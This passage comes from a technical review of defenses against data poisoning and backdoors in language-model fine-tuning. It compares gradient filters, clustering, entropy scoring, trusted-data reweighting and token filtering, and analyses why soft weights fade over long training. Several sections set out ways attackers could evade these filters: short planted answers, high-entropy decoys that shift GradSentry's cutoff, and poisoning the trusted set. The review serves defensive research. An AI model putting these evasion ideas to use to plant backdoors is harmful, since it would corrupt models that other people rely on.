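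Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on much simpler models. One was a linear spam classifier trained on 4,137 emails, which had a 3% error without poison. With 1% poison, the worst of 96 attacks raised SEVER's error to 7.3%. The other defenses, which included removing examples with high loss or large gradients, had worst-case errors of 13.4% to 20.5%. At 3% poison, SEVER's worst error was 13.5% after two rounds of filtering. The classifier had labeled some of the poisoned emails correctly, so they had zero gradient, and the filter could detect them only after it had removed others and the classifier had been retrained. This is the same masking problem that occurs in regression. A third round brought the error down to at most 7.4%.

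In regression on drug data with 10% poison, SEVER's squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.23 on clean data and 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defenses. Once the contamination was large enough, most of the other defenses did worse than removing nothing, because they mainly removed clean examples. None of these experiments went above 10% contamination, so they give little evidence of where SEVER breaks down.

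SEVER's most important assumption is that the clean gradients have no direction of large variance. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often has a few such directions. A fine-tuning set that mixes computer code with film reviews probably has at least one, and the filter could then remove examples of the smaller task and miss poison masked by the natural variation.

### Clipping and the geometric median

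Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a limit Δ to length Δ. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, writes the clipped mean of gradients g_1, …, g_n as

(1/n) Σ_i min(1, Δ/‖g_i‖) g_i,

so clipping is a reweighting with w_i = min(1, Δ/‖g_i‖). This is the weight from Huber's regression rule with the length of the gradient in place of the residual. A share ε of poisoned examples can contribute at most εΔ to the clipped mean.

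An earlier example had 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, with gradients five times as long as the clean ones. Without weighting, the poisoned examples contribute 500 units of gradient length and the clean examples 900, so the poisoned share is 36%. Clipping at the length of a clean gradient gives the poisoned examples a weight of 0.2 and reduces their share to 10%. Clipping can't reduce it further, because it limits the length of each gradient but not the number of poisoned examples. Poisoned examples whose gradients are no longer than clean ones keep their full weight.

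This applies only if the trainer clips each example's gradient separately. Most trainers clip the average gradient of a batch, which scales every example's gradient by the same factor and leaves the poisoned examples' share of the update unchanged.

The geometric median is the point z with the smallest total distance Σ‖g_i − z‖ to all the gradients. At the minimum, the unit vectors pointing from z to the gradients add up to zero, which we can rearrange as

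z = Σ w_i g_i / Σ w_i, with w_i = 1/‖g_i − z‖.

Each example therefore pulls on z with the same force, no matter how far away it is. The weights depend on z, so a program can alternate between computing the weights and updating z.

The geometric median has a breakdown point of 1/2, but its error below that point can be large. Diakonikolas and Kane note that the error can be on the order of ε√d when all the poison lies in one direction. Each gradient exerts a pull of fixed size on the median, and clean gradients spread theirs over thousands of directions while the attacker concentrates the poisoned ones in a single direction. In 4,096 dimensions at ε = 5%, balancing these pulls gives a shift of about 3.4 standard deviations. That is about 15 times the shift of 0.23 that a variance filter with λ = 1 can miss, even though both methods can have the same breakdown point.

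A trainer can use such an estimate at every step in place of the plain average. *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation* (Marchis and Loh, 2025) combines a version of the geometric median with faster forms of gradient descent, but its analysis assumes convex losses. Bounding the error at each step also doesn't by itself limit the error in the final model, and Hoang proves that attackers can still choose the result for some large linear models.

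### Clustering the examples

For language models, defenders have mostly looked for poisoned examples that form a group of their own. CUBE, a defense from 2022, trains a model on the suspect data, clusters the examples by the model's internal representations, and removes those outside the main groups. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, cluster gradients instead. Their method, GraCeFul, runs once before training:

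1. Compute each example's gradient for the output layer, the matrix that turns the model's last hidden state into scores for every token.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the gradient as a sum of slow and fast waves, and keep the slowest 1/64.
3. Compress the result to 32 numbers.
4. Split the examples into two clusters and delete the smaller one.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four question-answering datasets. In 10% of the examples, they added a trigger to the question and a sentence with a malicious link to the end of the correct answer. Without a defense, the attack succeeded 82–99% of the time. CUBE and GraCeFul reduced this to zero, but CUBE also removed a lot of clean data. On the trivia dataset FreebaseQA, CUBE's detection scores against the rare-word trigger imply that it deleted about 35% of the clean examples.

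GraCeFul missed some poison on WebQA, the smallest dataset. It caught 87% of the examples with the rare-word trigger, which would leave about 43 of 340 in the training set. The attack success rate was still zero, so those 43 weren't enough with this training recipe. (The measure counts only exact matches with the planted answer, so it may miss partial successes.)

The filter's effectiveness also depends on which layer the gradients come from. When Wu and colleagues took them from a LoRA matrix in the first layer, the attack still succeeded 60–99% of the time.

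GraCeFul can't tolerate a poisoned majority, because it always deletes the smaller of its two clusters. If the clusters separate clean and poisoned examples perfectly, contamination falls to zero for any ε below 1/2 and rises to 100% for any ε above it. This threshold is the classical upper limit on the breakdown point, and it applies here because GraCeFul uses only cluster size to decide which group to keep.

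When poison is very rare, the split may miss it, because the split follows the largest differences in the data and a small group contributes little to these. By the variance formula, a group that makes up 5% of the data adds 1 to the variance if it lies 4.6 standard deviations from the rest, but a group that makes up 0.3% has to lie 18 away to add as much. If the clean data has two natural groups, the split may fall between them, so that the method deletes one clean group and keeps some of the poison with the other. Density-based clustering, which CUBE uses, also needs enough nearby examples to recognize a group. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) reports that CUBE lowered the success rate of one attack only from 93.5% to 91.1% when 0.3% of a film-review dataset was poisoned.

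Clustering can discard many examples even when there is no poison. On a clean version of WebQA, GraCeFul kept only 52% of the examples because it has to produce two clusters and delete one.

### Scoring each example by its own gradient

The figure for clean WebQA comes from Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, who tried to avoid these problems by scoring each example separately. Their filter, published in May 2026, also uses the gradient of the output layer. This gradient is a matrix, and its singular values measure how much of it lies in each of several independent directions. GradSentry keeps an eighth of the rows and an eighth of the columns, computes the 16 largest singular values σ_1, …, σ_16, and divides each by their sum to get shares p_j. The score is the normalized entropy

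H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j / log 16.

The score is near 0 for a gradient with one dominant direction, 0.5 for one with four equally strong directions and no others, and 1 for one with 16 equally strong directions.

Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples score higher than clean ones. GradSentry draws a smoothed histogram of all the scores and sets the cutoff at the lowest point between the clean peak and the poisoned peak. If there aren't two peaks, it uses 0.7. Scoring takes 20–50 milliseconds per example for a model with seven billion parameters.

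They tested it on Llama-2-7B with the same four datasets and four kinds of trigger. At 10% contamination, GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and the attack success rate fell to zero from between 50% and 99.5%. It wrongly removed about 9% of the clean examples on WebQA but very few on the other datasets. They then varied the contamination from 1% to 90%. The comparison uses the F1 score, which is high only if a filter catches most of the poison and removes little clean data:

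| Contamination | GradSentry | CUBE and GraCeFul |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or less | Caught all poison, average F1 82% | Substantially lower F1 |
| More than 50% | Caught all poison, average F1 99% | F1 of 50% or less |

GradSentry therefore doesn't break down in this range against these attacks. At 90% contamination, a dataset of 5,000 examples would still yield a clean training set, but one of at most 500 examples.

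The classical ceiling doesn't apply to GradSentry because it treats the two groups asymmetrically, assuming in advance that high entropy means poison. It also computes the scores with the original model, so adding poison doesn't change any other example's score. If the cutoff separates all the poisoned scores from all the clean ones, the ratio r of poisoned to clean survival is zero at every ε.

The tolerance therefore holds only when the assumption is true. If an attacker can write poisoned examples with low entropy, GradSentry will keep them whether they make up 1% of the data or 90%.

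Zhao and colleagues attribute the high entropy to the two jobs a poisoned example has to do, answering the question normally and tying the trigger to the planted text. There may be a simpler explanation. For an answer of T tokens, the gradient is

Σ_t (p_t − e_t) h_tᵀ,

where p_t contains the model's token probabilities at position t, e_t marks the actual token, and h_t is the last hidden state. Each term adds at most one direction, so the gradient of a T-token answer has at most T nonzero singular values. If the loss covers only the answer, as is usual in supervised fine-tuning, the score can't exceed log T / log 16. This is 0.40 for three tokens and 0.75 for eight.

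GradSentry may partly be detecting long answers. Answers to trivia questions are often only a few tokens long, while every attack in these tests added the same sentence with a link, about a dozen tokens in total. The best cutoff on FreebaseQA was about 0.76, just above the highest possible score for an eight-token answer. If GradSentry does rely partly on length, it could fail on ordinary instruction data, where clean answers often run to hundreds of tokens, and it could miss a backdoor that makes the model give a short wrong answer.

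The adaptive attack that Zhao and colleagues tried doesn't settle this, because it kept the same malicious sentence and the poisoned answers remained long. The attacker knows how GradSentry works and adds ordinary sentences to the prompt, such as a request for a detailed and accurate response. The poisoned answer begins with the first 50% or 70% of the correct answer, followed by the malicious sentence. At 10% contamination, GradSentry still caught every poisoned example, and attack success rates fell from 66–100% without it to zero with it.

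Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this attack lowers the entropy only indirectly. A stronger attacker would search for poisoned text that minimizes the score while keeping the backdoor effective, which they leave to future work. They expect this search to be hard because text is discrete and the score depends on a gradient. However, an attacker may not need to optimize the score exactly if short planted answers are enough. An attacker with many examples could also shift the cutoff by planting decoys with very high entropy, so that the lowest point of the histogram falls between the decoys and the real poison.

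## Weights based on trusted data

A defender with trusted data can judge suspect examples by comparing them with it. Even one trusted example can be enough to raise the breakdown point above the limit of one half.

### Getting past one half

Davies and Gather's six numbers were 1.5, 1.8, 1.3 and the same three with λ added, and no symmetric rule could tell which group was clean. If the defender knows that 1.6 is a clean value and λ is large, they can tell that the first group is the clean one. The proof of the ceiling also fails when the defender has a trusted set V. The estimate is then T(y, V), and equivariance requires it to move by λ only when both y and V do, but the attacker can shift only y.

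A defender with a trusted set V can easily achieve a breakdown point of 1 by ignoring the untrusted data and training on V alone. It is harder to determine what a rule can extract from the untrusted data that is missing from V because V is too small or too narrow.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) covers datasets where only a share α of the examples is clean, even if α is far below one half. Its method, list-decodable learning, returns a short list of answers and guarantees that at least one is close to correct. If α is 10%, an attacker can fill the rest of the dataset with nine fabricated groups, each as large and as plausible as the clean one, so the list needs about ten entries. It doesn't have to be much longer, because each candidate needs the support of about 10% of the data. When estimating the mean of vectors whose variance is at most σ² in every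 direction, the best candidate is within about σ/√α of the truth, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is about 3.2σ at α = 10%.

Semi-verified learning uses a few trusted examples to choose a candidate from the list. Suppose the vectors have 4,096 dimensions and the defender has 20 trusted ones. Their average misses the true mean by about σ√(4,096/20), or 14σ, because small errors in thousands of directions add up. But to compare two candidates, the defender only needs the average's position along the line between them, where the error is about σ/√20, or 0.22σ. So 20 examples are far too few to estimate the mean but can be enough to pick the right candidate. These guarantees assume convex losses, so they don't cover language models.

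### Learning a weight for every example

The language-model methods go back to Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), who learned example weights for image classifiers in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*. At each step, their program works out whether a small training step on each example would lower the loss on the trusted set. If g_i is the example's gradient and g_V the average gradient of the trusted set, the weight is

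w_i ∝ max(0, g_V · g_i).

An example whose gradient opposes that of the trusted set gets a weight of zero. This works well if the trusted set resembles the task. In defenses against harmful fine-tuning, however, the trusted set often consists of harmful questions followed by refusals. A film review may have little to do with those, so the dot product g_V · g_i would be close to zero and its sign partly random.

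SEAL, the filter by Shen and colleagues, considers the end of training instead of a single step. It looks for selector parameters ω that

minimize (1/M) Σ_j ℓ(θ*(ω); v_j), where θ*(ω) minimizes (1/N) Σ_i σ_i(ω) ℓ(θ; z_i).

The v_j are the M trusted examples, the z_i are the N suspect ones, and σ_i(ω) = e^(ω_i) / Σ_k e^(ω_k) is a softmax, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model after every change to these weights. SEAL instead trains two models side by side: θ learns from the trusted data and the weighted suspect data, while θ̂ learns only from the weighted suspect data. An example loses weight if ℓ(θ; z_i) exceeds ℓ(θ̂; z_i), because it is then harder to fit alongside the trusted data.

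To save memory, Shen and colleagues mostly used a version that omits θ̂ by assuming it would fit every example perfectly. The update then depends only on the loss under θ, so the weights are again based on loss, but the trusted data keeps the loss on harmful answers high.

SEAL's main test mixed 90,000 ordinary instructions with 22,000 potentially harmful ones and kept the 80% that SEAL ranked highest. A perfect ranking would therefore have removed almost exactly the poison, but a real defender wouldn't know what fraction to remove. The trusted set was also as large as the suspect one. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on all the data, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. On harmful requests, Llama-3-8B won 69% of comparisons when fine-tuned on the data SEAL kept and 56% when fine-tuned on a random 80%.

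Another test of SEAL suggests that some of its benefit comes from training on less data. With Merlinite-7B, keeping the 20% of examples that SEAL ranked highest raised the safety win rate by 14 to 15 points, but keeping a random 20% also raised it by 15. The random sample is still about 20% poisoned, but it contains about 4,400 poisoned examples instead of 22,000. The ranking did help when the filter kept 80% of the data. SEAL then raised the win rate by 16 to 19 points, compared with 5 for random selection.

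A defender can also learn one weight for each source of data, such as each contractor. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do this in *ScaleBiO* by solving a similar two-level problem. They trained GPT-2 on 1,000 clean examples and a source of 9,000 examples whose answers they had replaced with a single period. Using another 1,000 clean examples as the trusted set, their method gave the corrupted source very little weight, although it made up 90% of the training data. Learning two weights is much easier than learning thousands, but an attacker who contributes mostly good examples would probably keep a high weight.

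### The Bayesian Data Scheduler

The Bayesian Data Scheduler, which Hu and colleagues published in October 2025, adjusts the weights during fine-tuning. Each step trains the model on a batch of trusted examples at full weight and a batch of uploaded examples at weights σ(w_i). It then changes the w_i to reduce Σ σ(w_i) ℓ_i(θ), the weighted loss on the uploaded data. (The method is Bayesian because it treats the weights as unknown quantities and adds noise to each step, so that the results approximate samples from their probability distribution.)

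The choice of σ matters a great deal. If the w_i are themselves the weights, the change in w_i is proportional to −ℓ_i. Losses are positive, so every weight falls, including those of clean examples. A sigmoid, which squeezes each weight between 0 and 1 separately, has the same problem. With a softmax over the whole dataset, the change is proportional to

−σ_i · (ℓ_i − Σ_k σ_k ℓ_k),

so examples with a loss below the weighted average gain weight and the others lose it. For example, take four examples with equal weights of 0.25 and losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.7. The average is 0.9, and the changes are proportional to +0.175, +0.15, +0.125 and −0.45.

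Hu and colleagues compared the three options on film reviews with 10% harmful examples. The softmax gave a harmful score of 1.2% and a task accuracy of 94%. The sigmoid gave 16.7% and 92%. With the plain weights, the harmful score was 16.5% and the accuracy was 0%, unchanged from before fine-tuning.

With reweighting, the harmful score stayed between 1.2% and 1.8% as contamination rose from 30% to 100% harmful examples. Booster, an earlier defense used for comparison, is applied before users upload any fine-tuning data. Its safety training penalizes the model if one training step on harmful examples would greatly reduce the loss on them. Booster's harmful score was 41% at 30% contamination, 68% at 40%, and about 77% from 50% onward.

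At 90% contamination, the upload contained only 100 film reviews, but the Scheduler's model still classified 93% of test reviews correctly. The trusted set contained no film reviews, so the model must have learned the task from the mostly poisoned upload. The run at 100% is less informative, because the upload contained nothing useful and Hu and colleagues used 5,000 trusted examples instead of 1,000.

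### How much the safety data does by itself

The Scheduler combines two defenses, since it adds refusals to the training data as well as weighting the upload. Hu and colleagues tested each part separately at 30% contamination:

| Setup | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| Weights but no safety data | 78.1% |
| Safety data but no weights | 11.2% |
| Both | 1.2% |

Adding safety data accounts for 67 of the 77 points, and the weights then remove about 90% of what remains. The first row exaggerates the contrast, though, because the Scheduler has no separate safety-training stage. Without the trusted data, the model gets no safety training, and the weights have nothing to keep the loss on harmful answers high.

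In the second row, 1,000 refusals outnumbered 300 harmful examples. It's unclear how well unweighted safety data would work at 90% contamination, where the two counts are nearly equal. The best evidence that the weights matter comes from a dataset of 10,000 examples, 3,000 of them harmful, where the harmful score was 1.3%, apparently with the usual 1,000 trusted examples. With only 100 trusted examples and 100 harmful ones, the score was 1.7%, while Booster's rose to 62%.

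These low scores warrant caution. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Antibody* that the subsets of BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers, commonly used for safety training, attack and testing overlap. Hu and colleagues drew on the same collection, so their trusted set may include refusals to some of the test questions. Their method is also sensitive to adding a prior that pulls each w_i gently toward a fixed value. This shouldn't matter much, but it raised the harmful score from 1.2% to at least 20%, even when the prior was very broad. In a separate test, the model refused 21% of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

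### Earlier defenses, and the count of harmful examples

Booster is one of three earlier defenses that both Hu and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues tested. Vaccine also changes the safety training, to make it withstand disturbances of the model's internal representations. Lisa alternates between trusted refusals and the upload during fine-tuning, with a penalty for moving too far in either phase, but it doesn't weight the examples. With a limit of 10% on the harmful score, Llama2-7B broke down in these ranges of contamination:

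| Defense | Film reviews (Hu and colleagues) | Math problems (Nguyen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–5% | 0–5% |
| Vaccine | 0–5% | 5–10% |
| Lisa | 0–5% | Above 25% |
| Booster | 10–15% | 20–25% |

Lisa was worse than Booster on film reviews but better on math problems. Part of the difference may come from the amount of trusted data. When Nguyen and colleagues cut the trusted set from 4,972 examples to 1,000, Booster's harmful score on math problems rose from 9% to 43% at 20% contamination. A breakdown point for these defenses is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task and the size of the trusted set.

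Booster's results also help with a question that the backdoor experiments left open, namely whether the share or the count of poisoned examples matters in harmful fine-tuning without a trigger. Hu and colleagues varied the size of the film-review dataset at a fixed 10% contamination, and the harmful score rose from 3.8% with 500 examples to 73.4% with 10,000. Their other runs, with 1,000 examples and varying contamination, include the same numbers of harmful examples:

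| Harmful examples | Score in a dataset of 1,000 | Score at 10% contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| 150 | 14.2% | 20.1% |
| 200 | 25.5% | 33.6% |
| 800 | 76.3% | 68.8% |
| 1,000 | 76.6% | 73.4% |

The score closely tracks the number of harmful examples. A thousand harmful examples mixed with 9,000 film reviews do almost as much damage as they do alone. The larger datasets were also trained for more steps, because the number of epochs stayed at 20, and film reviews do little to counteract harmful answers. Nguyen and colleagues found the same rise on math problems with 20% contamination, from 1.6% with 500 examples to 44.5% with 2,500.

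The Scheduler's score stayed near 1% at every size, so the number of harmful examples it tolerated rose to at least 3,000. The number a defense tolerates has to grow like this, or its breakdown fraction will shrink toward zero as datasets grow.

### Comparing each answer with a refusal

Antibody, published in March 2026, gets its weights from what the model has already learned in safety training. For each example in a batch, it compares the probability of the given answer y_i with that of a refusal chosen at random from a list of 100:

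s_i = log [P_θ(y_i | x_i) / P_θ(refusal | x_i)], w_i = e^(s_i) / Σ_k e^(s_k).

The sum runs over the batch. A safety-trained model should assign a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer, which makes s_i low for harmful examples. As the model learns the new task, s_i rises for the clean examples.

Suppose a batch of 16 contains 3 harmful examples, and every clean example has a score of 2. The weights then depend on the score of the harmful examples:

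| Harmful score s | Weight of each harmful example | Weight of each clean example | Harmful share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.004 | 0.076 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.026 | 0.071 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 18.8% |
| 3 | 0.128 | 0.047 | 38.5% |

Each extra point multiplies a harmful example's weight relative to a clean one by e (about 2.7). The protection is strong while the model is still more likely to refuse than to comply, but it can disappear quickly once the model starts to learn the harmful answers.

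The weights in each batch always add up to 1, even if the batch contains no clean examples. A batch of 16 will almost never be entirely harmful at 20% contamination, but about 19% of batches will be at 90%, and the model trains on those with the same total weight as any other batch. The Scheduler avoids this because its softmax covers the whole dataset. Nguyen and colleagues varied contamination only up to 25%, where Antibody's harmful score on math problems was 1.3%.

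An ablation at 20% contamination added the parts of the defense one at a time. Ordinary safety training followed by ordinary fine-tuning gave a harmful score of 23.9%. A form of safety training similar to Booster's, which keeps the gradients of harmful examples small, reduced it to 13.0%, and adding the weights reduced it to 4.4%. The last part simulates a harmful training step during safety training and teaches the model to refuse even after that step. This keeps the probability of the refusal high, which the weights depend on. Adding it reduced the score to 1.2%. The weights cut the score by about two-thirds when they were added, but most of the total reduction came from the two changes to safety training.

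A simple combination of two earlier defenses, Booster for safety training and Lisa for fine-tuning, came close to Antibody without weighting any examples. Averaged over three tasks, its harmful score for Llama-2-7B was 1.8%, against 1.3% for Antibody. For Gemma-2-9B it did better than Antibody, at 2.7% against 4.7%.

Antibody did much worse on AlpacaEval, a set of varied open-ended instructions, where its harmful score was 24.2% and Lisa's was 11.4%. One possible reason is answer length. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.8, the log-probability is −4.5 for an answer of 20 tokens and −22.3 for one of 100. If the refusals are equally likely, the formula as written would give the shorter answer more than 50 million times the weight. A short harmful answer could then outweigh a long useful one. Nguyen and colleagues assume answers of similar length in their derivation. But solutions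 to math problems also vary in length, so length is unlikely to be the full explanation. The AlpacaEval runs also lasted 100 epochs instead of 20, and there was only one run per method.

### Removing tokens instead of examples

An example can contain both useful and harmful material, and a single weight applies to both. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* that the first few tokens of an answer moved a model toward unsafe behavior the most, because that is where the model starts to refuse or comply. Leaving out the first five tokens of every answer improved safety but hurt performance on the task.

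Their method, TOSS, trains two reference models, one on harmful answers and one on good task data. Each token t in the upload gets the score

S(t) = log P_harmful(t) − log P_task(t),

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the preceding tokens. If the harmful model gives the word "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and the task model gives it 0.05, the score is log 12, or about 2.5. TOSS removes the 10% of tokens with the highest scores across the whole dataset and trains on the rest. This is hard filtering of tokens, and an example can lose all, some or none of its answer.

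Li and colleagues used the same mixture of 90,000 ordinary and 22,000 harmful examples as Shen and colleagues. On harmful requests, Llama-3-8B's win rate against plain fine-tuning was 88% with TOSS and 69% with SEAL. When 30%, 50% and 70% of the data was harmful, the win rate was 69% to 70% with TOSS and 60% to 65% with SEAL.

These numbers don't show that TOSS tolerates 70% contamination. The comparison model was trained on the same poisoned data, so it also becomes less safe as contamination rises, and a model can outperform it while still answering many harmful requests. If TOSS removed only 10% of the tokens in those runs, much of the poison probably remained. The harmful reference data also came from the same collection as the poison, so the defender had unusually good information about the attack.

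### When the trusted data is incomplete or poisoned

The reference data can determine whether a defense helps at all. Li and colleagues trained TOSS's harmful reference model for Llama-2-7B on 1,300, 1,000 or 500 examples, and the defended model's win rate on harmful requests was about 70%, 56% and 44%, respectively. With 500 examples, the defended model was less safe than one with no defense. An extended version, which twice adds the highest-scoring uploaded examples to the harmful reference data, reached about 74% in all three cases. Adding these examples makes the defense less dependent on the initial reference data, but it also lets the attacker's examples influence the filter.

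Trusted data can reveal a conflict only about behavior it covers. If 5% of normal inputs would expose the planted behavior, a random trusted set of 20 examples contains none of them 36% of the time, and a set of 100 contains none less than 1% of the time. If only one input in a thousand would expose it, a set of 100 contains none 90% of the time. A secret trigger may never appear in the trusted set.

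The Scheduler's trusted set covers only refusals to harmful questions. If the poison instead teaches the model to write subtly faulty code, those refusals do not keep the loss on that code high, and the code may gain weight if it is easy to learn. Hu and colleagues tested a smaller mismatch, with trusted data from BeaverTails and harmful examples from two other collections. The harmful score stayed between 0.8% and 1.9%. But the test questions also came from BeaverTails, so the result is weak evidence of how the defense handles the kinds of requests that appeared only in the attacker's data.

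An attacker who gets into the trusted set has a large advantage, because these defenses never reduce the weight of trusted examples. The effect is easiest to calculate for the rule of Ren and colleagues. Suppose a share q of the trusted set is poisoned, and clean and poisoned examples have gradients g_c and g_p. The trusted gradient is then

g_V = (1 − q) g_c + q g_p.

If the poison directly opposes the clean data, so that g_p = −g_c, the trusted-set gradient (1 − q) g_c + q g_p equals (1 − 2q) g_c. The rule therefore favors clean examples as long as q is below one half. This is the classical ceiling, applied to the trusted set instead of the upload.

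A backdoor is worse because it needn't oppose the clean data. If g_p is at right angles to g_c, a poisoned upload gets a weight proportional to q|g_p|², which is positive for any q above zero. With q = 5% and poisoned gradients five times as long as clean ones, its weight is proportional to 0.05 × 25 = 1.25, compared with 0.95 for a clean example. Five poisoned examples in a trusted set of 100 can therefore be enough for this rule to give poisoned uploads more weight than clean ones.

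## Whether soft weights keep their effect during long training

Even if a defense works as intended and gives every poisoned example a weight of 0.01, each training step still moves the model slightly toward the poisoned answers, and these small moves can add up over a long run. Researchers noticed this problem in work on importance weighting, which weights examples to correct for a difference between the training data and the data the model will later handle.

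### Weights that stop mattering

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 images, with up to 256 times as much weight on one class as on the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, that number no longer had any clear relation to the weights. Differently weighted models even tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of them gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% for models that differed only in their random starting parameters. (The 82% compares majority votes over nine runs, which tend to agree more than single runs do.)

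If a model has to get some training examples wrong, the weights influence which ones. This network could fit every image, so it didn't have to get any wrong. The same thing happened when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in each class, because the network could fit the wrong labels too. That is their closest test to poisoning, although the weights still depended on an image's class, not on whether its label was wrong.

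Deleting examples did have a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't reverse this.

### The maximum-margin direction

Logistic regression shows why the weights drop out. Each example has an input x_i and a label y_i of +1 or −1, and its margin u_i = y_i(θ·x_i) is positive if the model classifies it correctly. The weighted loss is

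Σ w_i log(1 + e^(−u_i)).

The data is separable if some θ makes every margin positive. Doubling that θ doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum, and θ keeps growing while its direction converges. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a θ of fixed length.

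Once the margins are large, an example's loss is about w_i e^(−u_i), which equals e^(−(u_i − log w_i)). A weight of 0.01 therefore has the same effect as adding 4.6 to the margin. This shift stays fixed while the margins grow without limit, so it matters less and less. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) gives another way to see this. A weight of 3 is equivalent to three copies of the example, and extra copies don't move the maximum-margin boundary. A weight of zero, however, removes the example, which can move the boundary.

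Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that, for any fixed M above 1, training converges to the same direction whatever the weights between 1/M and M, so the weights affect only how fast the model gets there. Their bound on the remaining distance after t steps shrinks like 1/log t, so halving the bound requires t² steps in total.

Xu and colleagues also found that weights keep their effect on data that the model can't separate. Suppose a dataset contains the same harmful question twice, once with a refusal at weight 1 and once with a harmful answer at weight 0.01. No model can give both answers a probability near 1. The weighted loss is lowest when the harmful answer has a probability of 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, and longer training won't raise that probability. But if the attacker adds a trigger to the question or rewords it, a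 flexible model can fit both examples. A small weight therefore gives lasting protection only where clean data directly contradicts the poison.

### A direction that only the poison uses

The simplest case is a poisoned example that depends on a direction in parameter space that no other example uses, such as a feature for a rare trigger. The clean data then neither helps nor hinders it. If the margin u starts at zero and we approximate the loss by w·e^(−u), gradient descent with small steps gives

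u′ = w·e^(−u).

Multiplying both sides by e^u turns this into (e^u)′ = w, so e^u = 1 + wt and

u = log(1 + wt).

Here t is the training time, meaning the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Training time t | Margin at weight 1 | Margin at weight 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.4 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 0.50 |
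| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 9.2 | 0.67 |

The margin depends on the weight w and the training time t only through their product, so a weight of 0.01 delays learning a hundredfold but doesn't prevent it. At full weight, the margin reaches 2.4 at time 10, which corresponds to a probability of about 92% in a choice between two answers. At weight 0.01, it reaches the same value at time 1,000. The margin never moves if the weight is zero, but small positive weights give no protection in the limit of long training.

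If m poisoned examples share the trigger, their weights add up and the margin becomes log(1 + mwt). A hundred poisoned examples at weight 0.01 then teach the backdoor as fast as one example at full weight, which is what remains if a hard filter misses one of the hundred. The filter therefore keeps its advantage in the limit only if it catches every example that carries the trigger. The backdoors in Souly et al. needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples at full weight, so this formula would predict 5,000 to 9,000 at weight 0.01, though this is a rough extrapolation from a very simple model.

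### Stopping before the weights fade

Fine-tuning is short, so how long the weights keep their effect matters more than what would happen with unlimited training. Byrd and Lipton tested this on BERT, an early language model from Google, by fine-tuning it to recognize whether two sentences mean the same thing. Trainers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs. With the more extreme weights, the share of sentence pairs that the model classified as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to stabilize. A trainer who stopped at the usual point would still have seen a clear effect from the weights.

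Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured whether weighting improved accuracy. They fine-tuned BERT on about 206,000 sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, so a model can learn to rely on them and do badly on the few pairs where they mislead. The method divides the data into six groups and keeps shifting weight toward groups with high loss. These are the accuracies on the worst group:

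| Training | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Until the model fits the data | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Stopped early | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Early stopping preserves the effect of the weights, whether or not the weights are good. Sagawa and colleagues chose the best stopping point for each method, but giving all six groups equal influence from the start still produced a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% for unweighted training.

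*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, January 2026) explains the benefit of stopping early using a simplified network in which each distinction between classes has a strength σ that is larger for common classes. The time the network takes to learn a distinction is proportional to 1/(σλ), where λ is the effective weight on it. If some classes are ten times as common as others, the network without weights takes about 3.2 times as long to learn the last distinction as the first. With suitable weights, it takes only 1.13 times as long, but both versions eventually reach the same solution.

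A defense against poisoning would use the same mechanism to slow the learning of a backdoor. Suppose that at equal weights the model would learn the backdoor ten times as fast as the clean task, which is plausible given how quickly image networks learn triggers. If the poisoned examples have weight 0.01, the model takes ten times as long to learn the backdoor as the task, so the trainer has to stop before then. At weight 0.2, the model still learns the backdoor first, so no stopping point gives a useful clean model. Zhao and Thrampoulidis assumed a squared loss and tested their account on handwritten digits, so these numbers are only illustrative for language models.

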